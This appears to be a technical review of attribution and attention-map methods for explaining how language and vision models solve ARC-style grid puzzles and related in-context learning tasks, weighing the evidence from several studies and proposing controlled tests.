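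The choice of output token matters even more. The first map explains a token in a wrong answer, so it shows what made that answer likely. If Mistral copied the test grid, the copied token would depend mainly on that grid, and the examples would matter little except for showing the format. Low scores on the moved cells would then result from the copying and wouldn't explain why Mistral copied. It might have failed to detect the movement, or detected it but been unable to reproduce it.

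The 7s may even have pushed Mistral towards the right answer, but too weakly to produce it. A gradient norm can't show this because it has no sign, but a contrastive erasure map comparing the 6 with the correct 0 could. If erasing the 7s raised the 6's score relative to the 0's, Mistral had used some information from the movement.

### Other reasons for the errors

Mistral may have been unable to read the grids well enough. Wu and colleagues showed it the test grids from the Move puzzles and asked for each grid's size, the corners of the coloured block and the transposed grid. Mistral gave the right size in 32% of cases, the right transpose in 2% and the right corners in none. A model that can't locate a block can hardly work out how far it moved, whichever cells it relies on. The question about corners was strict, since it required four coordinates in a fixed format, and a model might track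 a position it can't report, but 0% is still very low. Poor reading can't fully explain the failures of stronger models, because GPT-4o usually located the block and still failed most Move puzzles.

Many of Mistral's errors are also unlike the one in the map. In 36 of the 100 Move puzzles, its answer had the wrong dimensions, although moving a block never changes the size of the grid. A model that overlooked the movement and copied the test grid would get the size right.

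The way the prompt presents the grids is another possible explanation. Describing each grid by the coordinates of its coloured cells, which roughly quadrupled GPT-4o's score on Move, also raised its scores on Copy from 15% to 40% and on Mirror from 12% to 30%. Mistral's score rose from 2% to 5% on Move, but fell from 15% to 3% on Change Color and from 9% to 0% on Fill Internal. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mistral was too weak to process the descriptions. GPT-4o's improvement fits both this explanation and their reading of the maps. The examples showed the same changes as before, which suggests that the presentation mattered, but the descriptions also leave out all the black cells, which makes the relevant cells easier to find.

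Varying the distance and direction of the move gives a cleaner comparison. From each of 50 starting grids, the researchers made six puzzles that differed only in how the block moved. GPT-4o solved 24% of the puzzles when the block moved up by one cell, 17% when it moved up by three and 9% when it moved diagonally by one. The block stands out equally in all of these, so finding the relevant cells should be about equally hard. The model seems to have trouble working out the displacement or applying it.

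The order in which a model writes its answer also affects its accuracy. Wu and colleagues had the models mirror 100 small grids, once to the left and once to the right. GPT-4o solved 28% with the mirror image on the right and 13% with it on the left, and GPT-3.5 solved 20% and 11%. With the image on the right, the model writes the original half of each row first and can then reverse what it has just written. With the image on the left, it has to start with the reversed half. The whole test grid is in the prompt either way, so the researchers go too far when they say that this order keeps the model from using the test grid for the new part. Their result still shows that a model can do much worse on one version of a puzzle even when the relevant cells are the same in both. Some of the difference may arise before the model starts its answer, since it also reads the example outputs from left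 to right.

Some of the failures may also be due to unfamiliarity with the puzzles. Llama-3-8B solved 1% of the Move puzzles before fine-tuning, 13% after fine-tuning on all six operations, and 10% after fine-tuning on only the other five. Copy puzzles also involve shifting a block, so part of the gain without Move training could be knowledge about movement. By contrast, the model solved 27% of the Mirror puzzles after fine-tuning on all six operations, but only 5% when Mirror was left out.

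### How to test the idea

The rival explanations don't refute Wu and colleagues, and several causes could act together. Their maps suggest the hypothesis that a model tends to fail when its answer doesn't depend on the changed cells. Leavitt and Morcos recommend using visualisations this way, as a source of ideas that other experiments can prove wrong. If the hypothesis holds, then within one operation, maps of right answers should have a higher lift on the changed cells than maps of wrong answers.

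The sample needs many right answers and many wrong ones. Mistral's two right answers on Move are too few, but Llama-3-8B got 39 Change Color puzzles right and 61 wrong. If the lifts vary about equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more would be unlikely to be due to chance. In the same paper, fine-tuning on Move and Copy puzzles raised Mistral's score on Move from 2% to 25%. Maps of the same Move puzzles before and after this training would show whether the saliency shifts to the changed cells as the model improves.

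Before looking at any map, the researcher should settle which output cell to explain and which wrong value to compare it with. Otherwise it's easy to pick the cell with the most convincing picture. Several controls would help:

- Correct for colour, with an unmoved block in every grid and a lift over the coloured cells alone.
- Repeat the maps with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only part of the network or using a partly trained version, which are harder baselines to beat.
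- Swap the example outputs so that each input has the wrong partner. If the map hardly changes, it probably reflects the layout of the grids and has little to do with the relation between input and output.
- Change the distance in all the examples from two cells to one. A model that uses the moved cells should change its answer.

The last of these is the most informative, because it tests the dependence directly and needs no map. A map is useful only if it predicts such results. Leavitt and Morcos describe a related test with people, in which saliency maps did not help participants predict how a model would answer questions about images. For grid puzzles, one could show people the maps, hide the model's answers, and ask them to guess which answers were right.

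### Attention maps from vision models

Researchers have also drawn attention maps for models that treat the grid as a picture. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained VARC, a small vision transformer with 18 million parameters, on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 54.5% of the evaluation tasks in the original ARC, with two attempts per puzzle.

For each new puzzle, VARC first trains on the solved pairs and on 50 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of the puzzle, and learns a vector called a task token that stands for the puzzle. It then receives only the test grid and this token. Its attention maps therefore show how the network applies a rule after training has changed its weights. They can't show which example mattered or whether the model compared an example's input with its output.

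One set of maps shows, layer by layer, how strongly a single cell's query matches the keys at all the other cells. The puzzle requires the model to copy colours from a small palette in the grid. In layer 8, every cell that Hu and colleagues display matches its own palette cell most strongly, and they conclude that the model can reason correctly about which cell to copy from. This is better evidence than a general impression that the dark cells are in the right places, because each cell has one correct source and the map could easily have turned out wrong. But the example comes from one puzzle, and the maps plot the scores before the softmax. This makes the shading hard to interpret, because a difference of 3 between two scores means that one cell gets about 20 times the attention weight of the other.

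For a second puzzle, whose rule extends coloured lines from a 3×3 pattern in eight directions, Hu and colleagues average the attention weights over all cells in a layer. Some layers attend mostly to the pattern, and layers 7 to 9 attend to the lines, which the researchers link to the rule. The average doesn't show which cell attends to which, so it can't confirm that the cells on a line attend to the right starting point. Some of the concentration comes from VARC's design, which blocks all attention to the empty canvas around the grid.

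Hu and colleagues describe the same progression in each of four further puzzles. VARC's early layers mostly attend to nearby cells, its middle layers attend across rows and columns, and its late layers do something more specific to the puzzle. VARC failed one of the four, so an orderly series of maps doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

They also did not block any of the attention to see whether the output changed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of experiments that switch heads off, concludes that a plausible attention pattern does not guarantee that the head affects the output. In the palette puzzle, recolouring one palette cell would show whether the correct output cells change to match, but showing that the colour travels through the attention in layer 8 would require blocking that attention.

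In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) redesigned their model after studying an attention map. They trained a separate small network for each ARC task on about a million generated examples, so these networks did not have to find a rule from a few pairs either. One task was to pick out the largest rectangle in a multicoloured grid, and an early version of the model solved only 12% of the test cases. The researchers mapped the attention of every head in the last layer as the model predicted a green cell inside the rectangle. No head separated the rectangle from its surroundings, and the model seemed to confuse green cells inside it with green cells outside.

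Li and colleagues suspected that the model had too little information about position. They let it learn how much weight to give to positions, made attention depend on the distance between cells, and labelled each cell with the object it belonged to. The new version solved 83% of the test cases for this task, and the average over all 400 tasks rose from 66% to 75%. When they removed the changes one at a time on a sample of 100 tasks, removing the distances lowered the score by 18 percentage points, and removing either of the others lowered it by less than 6. The rectangle task was not in that sample, so it's unclear which change helped on it. The object labels may account for much of the improvement, because they can mark the rectangle before the model applies attention.

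## Tests in which the decisive example is known

Nobody knew in advance which examples Mistral or the vision models needed, so their maps could look sensible and still be wrong. Ye and colleagues wrote prompts in which the decisive example is known. All the other examples fit two different rules, and the decisive one fits only one of them. If a model answers correctly, it has presumably used the decisive example, and a good attribution method should give that example a high score. The prompts contain strings of letters and short sentences instead of grids, but they have the same structure as the sliding-block puzzle, where only the first example rules out "slide to the right edge".

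### The six tasks

In the Add-or-Multiply task, for example, the prompt contains pairs such as aa → aaaa and hh → hhhh, which fit both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". The decisive example might be vvv → vvvvv, which fits only the first rule, so the test input i becomes iii. If it is vvv → vvvvvv instead, the answer is ii.

| Task | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Output the letter in a fixed position, such as the third | Output the letter that differs from the others |
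| Add-or-Multiply | Add a fixed number of letters | Multiply the number of letters |
| Verb-Object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense-Article | True if the verb ends in -ing | True if the sentence starts with "The" |
| Pos-Title | True if the sentence has an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |
| Associative-Recall | Output the value given earlier for the same key | (no second rule) |

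Associative-Recall is a baseline with nothing to infer, since the model only has to look up a pair such as g → 3.

Each task has 360 questions, and in the five tasks with two rules, each rule is correct for half the questions. The researchers used prompts with 10, 50 and 100 examples and put the decisive example in a random position other than the first. A model processes the prompt from left to right, so if the decisive example came first, the second example would become the decisive one.

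Top-1 accuracy measures how often a method gave the decisive example the highest score, and top-2 accuracy measures how often that example was among the two highest. Top-2 is included because the decisive example may not be enough to identify the rule by itself. For instance, vvv → vvvvv also fits the rule "always write five letters", which any of the other examples rules out. With 10 examples, random guessing would score 10% on top-1 and 20% on top-2.

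The six models were Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Mistral-7B. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them separately on each task, using different letters and words from those in the test, because a model that can't do the task has no rule-finding to explain. They didn't fine-tune the largest Gemma-2 on Associative-Recall, which it could already do. After fine-tuning, most models answered over 97% of the questions correctly. The lowest score was 85.5%, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on Linear-or-Distinct.

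### Which methods found the decisive example

Erasure did best overall on both measures, partly because the tasks are meant to be unsolvable without the decisive example. The researchers acknowledge that this favours erasure. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually beat its two refinements, especially on top-2, and integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy in all six tasks. Attention weights did poorly. Simply picking the example whose spelling was closest to the test question and its answer worked fairly well, though the gradient norm often did better.

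No method was reliable on Verb-Object, Tense-Article or Pos-Title, and some often failed even on Associative-Recall, which only requires finding a repeated key. That is about the easiest test for an attribution method, so these failures are a reason to doubt maps of harder tasks.

The researchers also put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to name the single most helpful example. Larger models chose more accurately, notably on Linear-or-Distinct and Associative-Recall, while the gradient methods tended to get worse as the models grew. On the smallest Gemma, the accuracy of the model's own choices fell steadily as the prompt went from 10 to 100 examples. The gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved, even though the chance rate for top-1 fell from 10% to 1%.

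The paper doesn't explain why the gradient methods do worse on larger models, and five of the six models have at most 13 billion parameters, so extending the trend to the far larger models that now solve most ARC puzzles would be risky. Those models also tend to write out their reasoning before answering, which causes a separate problem. Ye and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma do this on Add-or-Multiply, and scored the examples for the final answer only.

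| Method | Top-1 (%) | Top-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| Input×gradient | 14.9 | 29.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 22.7 |

Erasure was the best method when there was no written reasoning, but it was at chance here, and most of its score went to the written reasoning. The gradient norm did somewhat better than chance on top-2, but it would still miss the decisive example in most prompts.

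The researchers kept only the questions that the model got right, so none of these figures show how to read a map of a failure, such as the one of Mistral leaving the 6 where it was. A model that gives the wrong answer may have ignored the decisive example, or used it and then made a mistake, and no one has checked whether the methods can distinguish the two. Fine-tuning is a smaller concern, because the methods showed similar patterns on the original models, though with lower scores on the three hardest tasks.

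### Default rules

Since the tasks are supposed to be unsolvable without the decisive example, erasure should have identified it nearly every time. To see why it didn't, Ye and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma only the ambiguous examples. The model often strongly favored one rule. On Linear-or-Distinct, it answered 98.0% of questions correctly when the fixed-position rule was the right one, and 0.5% when the other rule was.

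| Task | Preferred rule | Correct without the decisive example, when that rule is right (%) | Erasure, top-1 (%) | Erasure, top-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Fixed position | 98.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Add-or-Multiply | Multiply | 65.5 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Verb-Object | Verb | 100.0 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Tense-Article | Verb form | 98.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Pos-Title | Adjective | 68.5 | 51.1 | 59.0 |

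When the right rule is also the model's default, removing the decisive example doesn't change the model's answer, so that example's erasure score is close to zero. This accounts for the figures around 50% quite well. Suppose a model always falls back on the same rule, and that rule is right for half of the questions. On those questions, erasure can only pick an example at random, which finds the decisive one 10% of the time. If erasure always finds it on the other half, the overall top-1 accuracy is 55%.

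Pos-Title looks like an exception, because erasure did far worse there than on Add-or-Multiply even though Gemma's preference was only slightly stronger. The 68.5% may be an average over questions on which Gemma had a firm default, but not always the same one. That default would then be right for half of the questions, since each rule is correct equally often. On Add-or-Multiply, Gemma may have been undecided, so the decisive example made a difference almost every time. The published averages are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

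Probability theory gives the same picture. A common account of in-context learning treats it as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with some preference among the tasks it learned in training and the examples shift it. For two rules and a set of examples $E$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\prod_{n}\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid A)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid B)}$$

where $\pi$ is the initial preference. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that under this account the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that the examples carry evidence that separates the right task from its rivals. An ambiguous example carries none. If its input is equally likely under both rules, its factor in the product is 1, and ninety-nine such examples leave the model where it started. The decisive example makes rule B impossible and raises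 the probability of rule A to 1. Erasing it therefore lowers that probability by $1-\pi(A)$, which is 0.02 for a model with a 98% preference for A and 0.98 for one with a 2% preference. In an ideal reasoner even a drop of 0.02 would be the largest in the prompt. In a real model, removing any example shifts the probabilities a little, and a drop that small is easily lost.

A low erasure score on the decisive example can thus mean either that the model failed to use the example or that its output would have been consistent with the example anyway. The same difficulty arises with documents in ordinary question answering. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and then gave them passages from those texts as context, mixed with passages they had never seen. They compared how four attribution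 methods ranked the passages before and after the fine-tuning. The agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The three methods that work from output probabilities gave lower scores once the model had learned the material. They then adapted the methods to tell learned passages from new ones, and the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Faster versions of erasure have the same problem. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to approximate the erasure scores of all parts of a prompt at once, with fewer passes through the model. Even a perfect approximation would give the same scores as erasure, so it would also miss an example that confirms the default.

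A strong default had already been a problem for saliency maps in an early study of sentiment analysis. In *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave models four labeled film reviews, then swapped the labels so that praise counted as negative. A model that follows the examples rather than its training should reverse its answers. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy against the normal labels fell from 96% to 73% with four swapped examples, and to 17% with eight. GPT-2 did poorly with either set of labels, and swapping them affected it much less.

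Liu and colleagues expected that swapping the labels would make them less salient in GPT-2, which can't override its training, and more salient in InstructGPT, which partly can. In GPT-2, the labels' average saliency fell for all 20 test reviews (p < 0.001). In InstructGPT it rose for 16 of 20, but the difference in averages was not significant (p = 0.23). The comparison is weak because they used integrated gradients for GPT-2 but LIME for InstructGPT, whose internals weren't public. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered prompts. To save money, they used only five alterations per review, which left many scores at zero. The GPT-2 result still matters because the model's saliency map changed clearly and consistently while its answers changed little.

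### A grid version

Designers of grid puzzles also use decisive examples. For *ARCANA* (2026), a recent set of puzzles, they looked for other rules that might seem plausible, then added or changed examples until only the intended rule fitted. A grid version of the test would therefore be easy to build. The one below is an illustration with made-up probabilities. Each grid has a single row.

```
000700 → 000007
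00900  → 00009
020000 → 000200
60000  →
```

Rule A moves the coloured cell two places to the right, and rule B moves it to the right edge. The first two examples fit both rules and the third fits only A. For the test grid, A gives 00600 and B gives 00006.

The two answers first differ in the third cell, where A has a 6 and B has a 0. A contrastive map should therefore compare the 6 with a 0 in that cell (assuming that each digit is a separate token). Comparing the 6 with a 7 would address why the model chose that colour, and the map would probably highlight the 6 in the test grid. Comparing the 0 in the first cell with a 6 would address why the cell moved at all, which all three examples show equally well.

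The fifth cell also differs between the rules, but the model can put a 0 there just because it has already written the 6. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, gives a similar example in which a model has translated "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and integrated gradients are used to explain the word "noir". If every earlier word can receive attribution, most of it goes to "Le chien est". If only the English prompt can, most of it goes to "black". Both maps are correct, but they measure different things, so Nguyen recommends stating which output and which score a map explains, what it holds fixed, which inputs can receive attribution and how the model generates its text. For the grid, the map would explain the difference in probability between 6 and 0 in the third cell, hold the two zeros already written fixed, and give attribution only to the three examples.

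Suppose three models solve the puzzle, each giving the 6 a probability of 0.9 and the 0 a probability of 0.1. They differ only in what they do without the third example.

| Default rule | 6 without the third example | 0 without the third example | Contrastive erasure score of the third example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (right edge) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A (two to the right) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

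The last model would appear to have ignored the decisive example. To check, the researcher can change that example to 020000 → 000002, so that B becomes the right rule and the answer is 00006. If the model gives the 0 in the third cell a probability of 0.9 and the 6 a probability of 0.1, the decisive example's score for 0 over 6 is 1.56. The scores from the two versions add up to 1.6 for all three models, because removing the decisive example leaves the same prompt in both versions. Their average, 0.8, does not depend on the default. It is also half the difference between the model's preferences for 6 over 0 in the two intact versions, so the researcher could get it by changing the example and comparing the outputs, without any map.

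The third example alone would also fit "move to the fourth cell", which gives 00060, but either of the other two examples rules this out. Erasing only one of those two may therefore have no effect. A real test should also swap the decisive example with the second one in half of the prompts, because here it comes right before the test grid and might score highly for that reason alone. Replacing the decisive example with an ambiguous one such as 000200 → 000002, instead of deleting it, would keep the number of examples constant.

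People seem to have strong defaults on grids. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles as short programs, and these suggest that people often settle on a rule simpler than the right one. Whether language models also have strong defaults is an open question. If they also settle on overly simple rules, erasure will tend to miss decisive examples in puzzles with simple rules and find them in puzzles where the simple guess is wrong.

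### The disagreement over integrated gradients

Integrated gradients were the weakest gradient method in Ye and colleagues' tests. Datta, Wang and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion in a workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that the method reliably captures how individual examples influence a model's predictions. They also found that later examples generally get higher scores, which agrees with studies that don't use gradients.

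The two studies may partly be measuring different things. An example can influence an answer by showing the format or the possible labels, so a method that measures influence faithfully need not rank the decisive example first. Ranking it first would be wrong when the model's default is already right. But this can't be the whole explanation. Erasure also measures influence, and it found the decisive example more often than integrated gradients did on the same questions, so integrated gradients must have missed some real influence.

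Position could explain more of the disagreement. If later examples influence the answer more, and integrated gradients give them higher scores for whatever reason, the scores will match influence on average. The method might still fail to identify which of two neighbouring examples mattered. Ye and colleagues removed most of this advantage by placing the decisive example at random, but the accuracy of every method still varied with its position, in ways that differed between tasks. On Associative-Recall, for instance, integrated gradients did better when the decisive example came near the end.

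Position has a large effect on other gradient scores as well. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) mixes 10 relevant examples with 40 irrelevant ones in 30 random orders and measures the gradient norm at each position in the prompt. The scores are higher at both ends than in the middle, and highest near the question. Because the order was random, this pattern can't come from the content of the examples. It may reflect what the model uses, but some of it could come from the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares several attribution methods on the same text classifiers and finds that they differ in how strongly they favour certain sentence positions. For BERT, an older language model, integrated gradients were among the most biased.

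Technical choices also affect the results. Datta and colleagues conclude that some prompt formats suit the method better than others, and Ye and colleagues got lower accuracy with padding tokens as the reference than with zeros. Moving the decisive example through every position in otherwise identical prompts, and checking at each one whether integrated gradients agree with erasure, would be a direct way to settle the disagreement. Until someone does this, a high integrated-gradients score on the last example of a grid puzzle is poor evidence that the model relied on it.

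### Attention in selected heads

The poor result for attention weights also needs qualifying, because Ye and colleagues summed the weights without first finding out which heads matter. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked only at heads they had shown to help the model do the task. To find them, they shuffled the examples' outputs in a prompt so that the examples made no sense, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, they kept the 20 best of 208 heads.

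The prompts contain two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one. In a past-tense task, let → let fits both "past tense" and "copy the word", while make → made fits only "past tense". In prompts with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention that the selected heads gave to the examples. They made up 30% of the examples, so the lift is about 2. When the researchers blocked attention between the examples, so that the model processed each one separately, the figure fell to 32%. The heads' preference in this task therefore depended mostly on the model relating the examples to one another, as one would expect if it is working out a rule.

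The preference also depended on the content of the examples, not just their position. When Wang and colleagues overwrote the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared. In prompts where every example pointed to the same rule, the heads mostly favoured the latest examples. A peak on the last example can therefore reflect a general preference for recent examples, even in heads that matter to the model's answer.

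These results are compatible with the earlier failure. The selected heads make up about a tenth of the total, so a sum over all heads could easily hide what they do. The 61% is an average over 100 prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the map of a single prompt would put an unambiguous example first. The tasks are also easier than finding one example among ten, because they are single-word mappings such as translation and capitalisation, and most prompts contain several unambiguous examples. Finally, the researchers had to intervene in the model to learn which heads to look at. A grid puzzle would need the same work before the attention map could be used, so the map could not replace it.

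## Whether focused attention goes with correct answers

To tell whether attention on the relevant cells is typical of right answers, a researcher has to compare maps of many right answers with maps of many wrong ones. Several recent papers do this, but with pictures or text questions instead of ARC-style grids. Their results range from a moderate link between attention and correctness to no link, and in one case models attended more to the key text when they were wrong.

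### Visual puzzles

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzles most like ARC. It tests 18 vision-language models, which are language models that also take images, on 800 multiple-choice puzzles adapted from intelligence tests. In some, the model has to find what five of six figures have in common. In others, it has to recognise a rotated shape or predict where the holes will be when a folded sheet of paper is unfolded. People averaged about 80%, while the best models, such as Gemini 2.5, scored below 50%.

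For 200 of the puzzles, the researchers measured the share of attention that fell on the correct option while the model wrote its reasoning, averaged over the heads of the last layer. They don't name the model when describing this analysis. The share correlated at 0.34 with whether the answer was right, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation. Correcting for uninformative background attention, the image counterpart of attention sinks, raised the correlation to 0.41.

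On the 87 right answers, the correct option received 24% of the attention and the other options averaged 16% each. On the 113 wrong answers, the option that the model chose received 18% and the correct one 17%, which is no real difference. This helps to rule out the possibility that the correct option received 24% only because the model was about to pick it, since the chosen option should then stand out on wrong answers too.

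Sinha and colleagues also report an accuracy of only 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The model got 43.5% of all 200 puzzles right, and if attention on the correct option correlates positively with accuracy, the top quarter should score higher than that, at around 65% if the attention scores are roughly normally distributed. Also, a quarter of 200 is 50 puzzles, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 35.7%.

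They conclude that good attention is necessary for a right answer but not sufficient. It is true that good attention is not sufficient, even without the odd figure, since 65% would still leave many failures with good attention. But it is doubtful that good attention is necessary, because, judging by the spread of the scores, about one in five right answers had less attention on the correct option than the average wrong answer did.

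In a grid task the model has to write the answer rather than pick it from the picture, so the nearest equivalent to attention on the correct option would be attention on the changed cells or on the decisive example. Guessing also weakens the correlation in multiple-choice puzzles, because a model can guess correctly without focused attention. With four or six options per puzzle, a model that knew 53 of the 200 answers and guessed the rest would get about 87 right, 34 of them by luck. Guessing a whole output grid almost never works, so the correlation on grids could be higher.

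### The right place and the wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested several families of models on questions about text in photos and documents, such as receipts. People had drawn boxes around the evidence in each picture, and the researchers compared the attention per image token inside and outside the boxes at each layer. In the later layers, tokens inside the boxes clearly received more attention, even on questions that the model got wrong. On some of these questions the model refused to answer, and on others it invented something or gave only part of the answer. The paper plots right and wrong answers separately but gives no single figure for the gap between them, so focus on the evidence may still have been somewhat weaker when the model was wrong.

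Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found much the same in four models that read long passages of text as images: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph. In the first half of the layers, the evidence received no more attention than the rest of the page. From the middle layers on, it received much more. This pattern across layers was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, though attention on the evidence was slightly lower for wrong ones, mostly in GLM-4.1V and Glyph, a further-trained version of GLM-4.1V.

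A model that attends to the evidence and still fails may be struggling to use the evidence rather than to find it. To test this, Zeng and colleagues printed the evidence 1.5 times larger and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again. The change turned 219 wrong answers into right ones and 55 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. They conclude that using the evidence is largely the bottleneck.

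Larger print makes text easier to find as well as easier to read, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Of the 685 questions the model first got wrong, 466 stayed wrong even with the evidence enlarged.

In both papers, the evidence usually contains all or most of the answer as text, whereas a grid prompt doesn't state the rule. A model that attends to the 7s in the first input and output still has to compare their positions, work out the distance and apply it to the 6. It can go wrong at any of these steps even when its attention is in the right place, so failures with well-focused attention may be even more common on grids.

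### Sharp and scattered attention

People who look at a map often notice first how sharp it is, whether the attention falls on one spot or all over the picture. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharpness predicts correctness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They used 3,090 questions: 1,000 about whether an object is in a picture, 2,000 about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended ones. One of their two measures is the entropy of the map,

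$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of the attention on image patch $s$. It is zero if one patch gets everything and grows as the attention spreads out. The other measure counts the separate areas of strong attention beyond the first.

Correctness had almost no correlation with either entropy (−0.012) or the number of areas (0.001), and the confidence intervals exclude correlations stronger than about 0.05 in either direction. The maps did contain some information about correctness. A neural network trained on the full maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.725), compared with 50% for guessing. But this information lay in complex patterns across layers that a person couldn't see in a heatmap.

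Mann and colleagues also found that in about 15 of 100 failures sampled from LLaVA, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. The model might attend only to a chair and then say there was no chair. About 22% of right answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about a whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. The researchers think these opposite patterns explain the near-zero correlation. The patterns can't explain all of it, because sharpness also failed to predict correctness on the 1,000 object questions alone, with an AUROC of 0.50 for each model. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many right answers had tightly focused attention.

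*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations for the same three models and the same number of questions, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence. Both describe a model that was shown a picture of three baseball players. Its attention formed three distinct areas, one for each player as far as the researchers could tell, but it answered "Four" with 92% confidence. A model solving a grid task could similarly attend to the right block but move it the wrong distance.

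These results are a reason to distrust a general impression of focus in maps on grid tasks. They apply less to lift, which measures where the attention falls. A map with all its weight on one irrelevant black cell is perfectly sharp but has zero lift. How sharp a good map should be also depends on the rule, since moving a block changes a few cells while scaling a grid involves all of them.

### More attention on wrong answers

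*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) is the only one of these studies to use text alone. Nguyen and Salim asked ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. For 500 false claims, they measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers.

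In all ten models, this share was higher when the answer was wrong. The increase ranged from 1% in Llama 3.2 3B to 86% in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, where the share rose from 3.8% to 7.1%. The increase was statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.2 3B, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the claims.

The likely reason is that the models were checking whether X is true instead of answering the question they were asked. Another language model sorted 9,000 of their written answers by type of reasoning and classified 42.9% as fact-checks. On false claims, the fact-checking answers were right 25.1% of the time and the others 75.8%. Attention to the claim may therefore be a sign of fact-checking. Obviously false claims may also attract both attention and a correction, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the attention causes the errors.

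In grid tasks, the cells that are relevant to the right rule can be just as relevant to a wrong one. "Move the block two cells to the right" and "slide the block to the right edge" both depend on where the block was and where it went. A model following either rule would likely attend to the changed cells, so a map that highlights them can't show which rule the model follows.

### Why the results differ

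| Study | Material | Attention measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | 200 visual puzzles | Share on the correct option, last layer | Correlation of 0.34 with correctness |
| Liu and colleagues | Text in photos and documents | Attention per token on the evidence, by layer | Later layers favour the evidence on right and wrong answers |
| Zeng and colleagues | Passages shown as images | Attention per token on the evidence, by layer | Nearly the same on right and wrong answers |
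| Mann and colleagues | 3,090 questions about pictures | Sharpness, wherever the attention falls | Correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 |
| Nguyen and Salim | 500 false claims in text | Share on the claim, all heads and layers | 1% to 86% higher on wrong answers |

The studies disagree partly because some measure how sharply attention is focused and others measure whether it is in the right place. Attention can be sharply focused on the wrong place, so a correlation of zero for one measure doesn't contradict a correlation of 0.34 for the other.

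The choice of layers also matters. Liu and colleagues tested how well attention from different layers of Gemma 3 4B separates evidence from the rest of a picture. The AUROC was 51%, barely better than chance, with a method that uses only the last layer, 60% with the average of all layers, and 80% with the few layers that had done best on a small set of examples. Sinha and colleagues used only the last layer, so their correlation might have been higher with better layers. A null result from one layer, or from an average over all of them, doesn't show that the model failed to find the evidence.

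Even with a perfect measure of whether a model has found the evidence, the link with correctness would depend on why the model fails. Leaving out lucky guesses,

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{finds})\times P(\text{uses}\mid\text{finds})$$

Two hypothetical models each solve 45 of 100 tasks. The first finds the evidence in 90 tasks and uses it correctly in 45 of them. The second finds it in only 50 tasks but also uses it correctly in 45.

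| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 45 | 45 |
| Failures with the evidence found | 45 of 55 | 5 of 55 |
| Chance of a right answer, given that it found the evidence | 50% | 90% |

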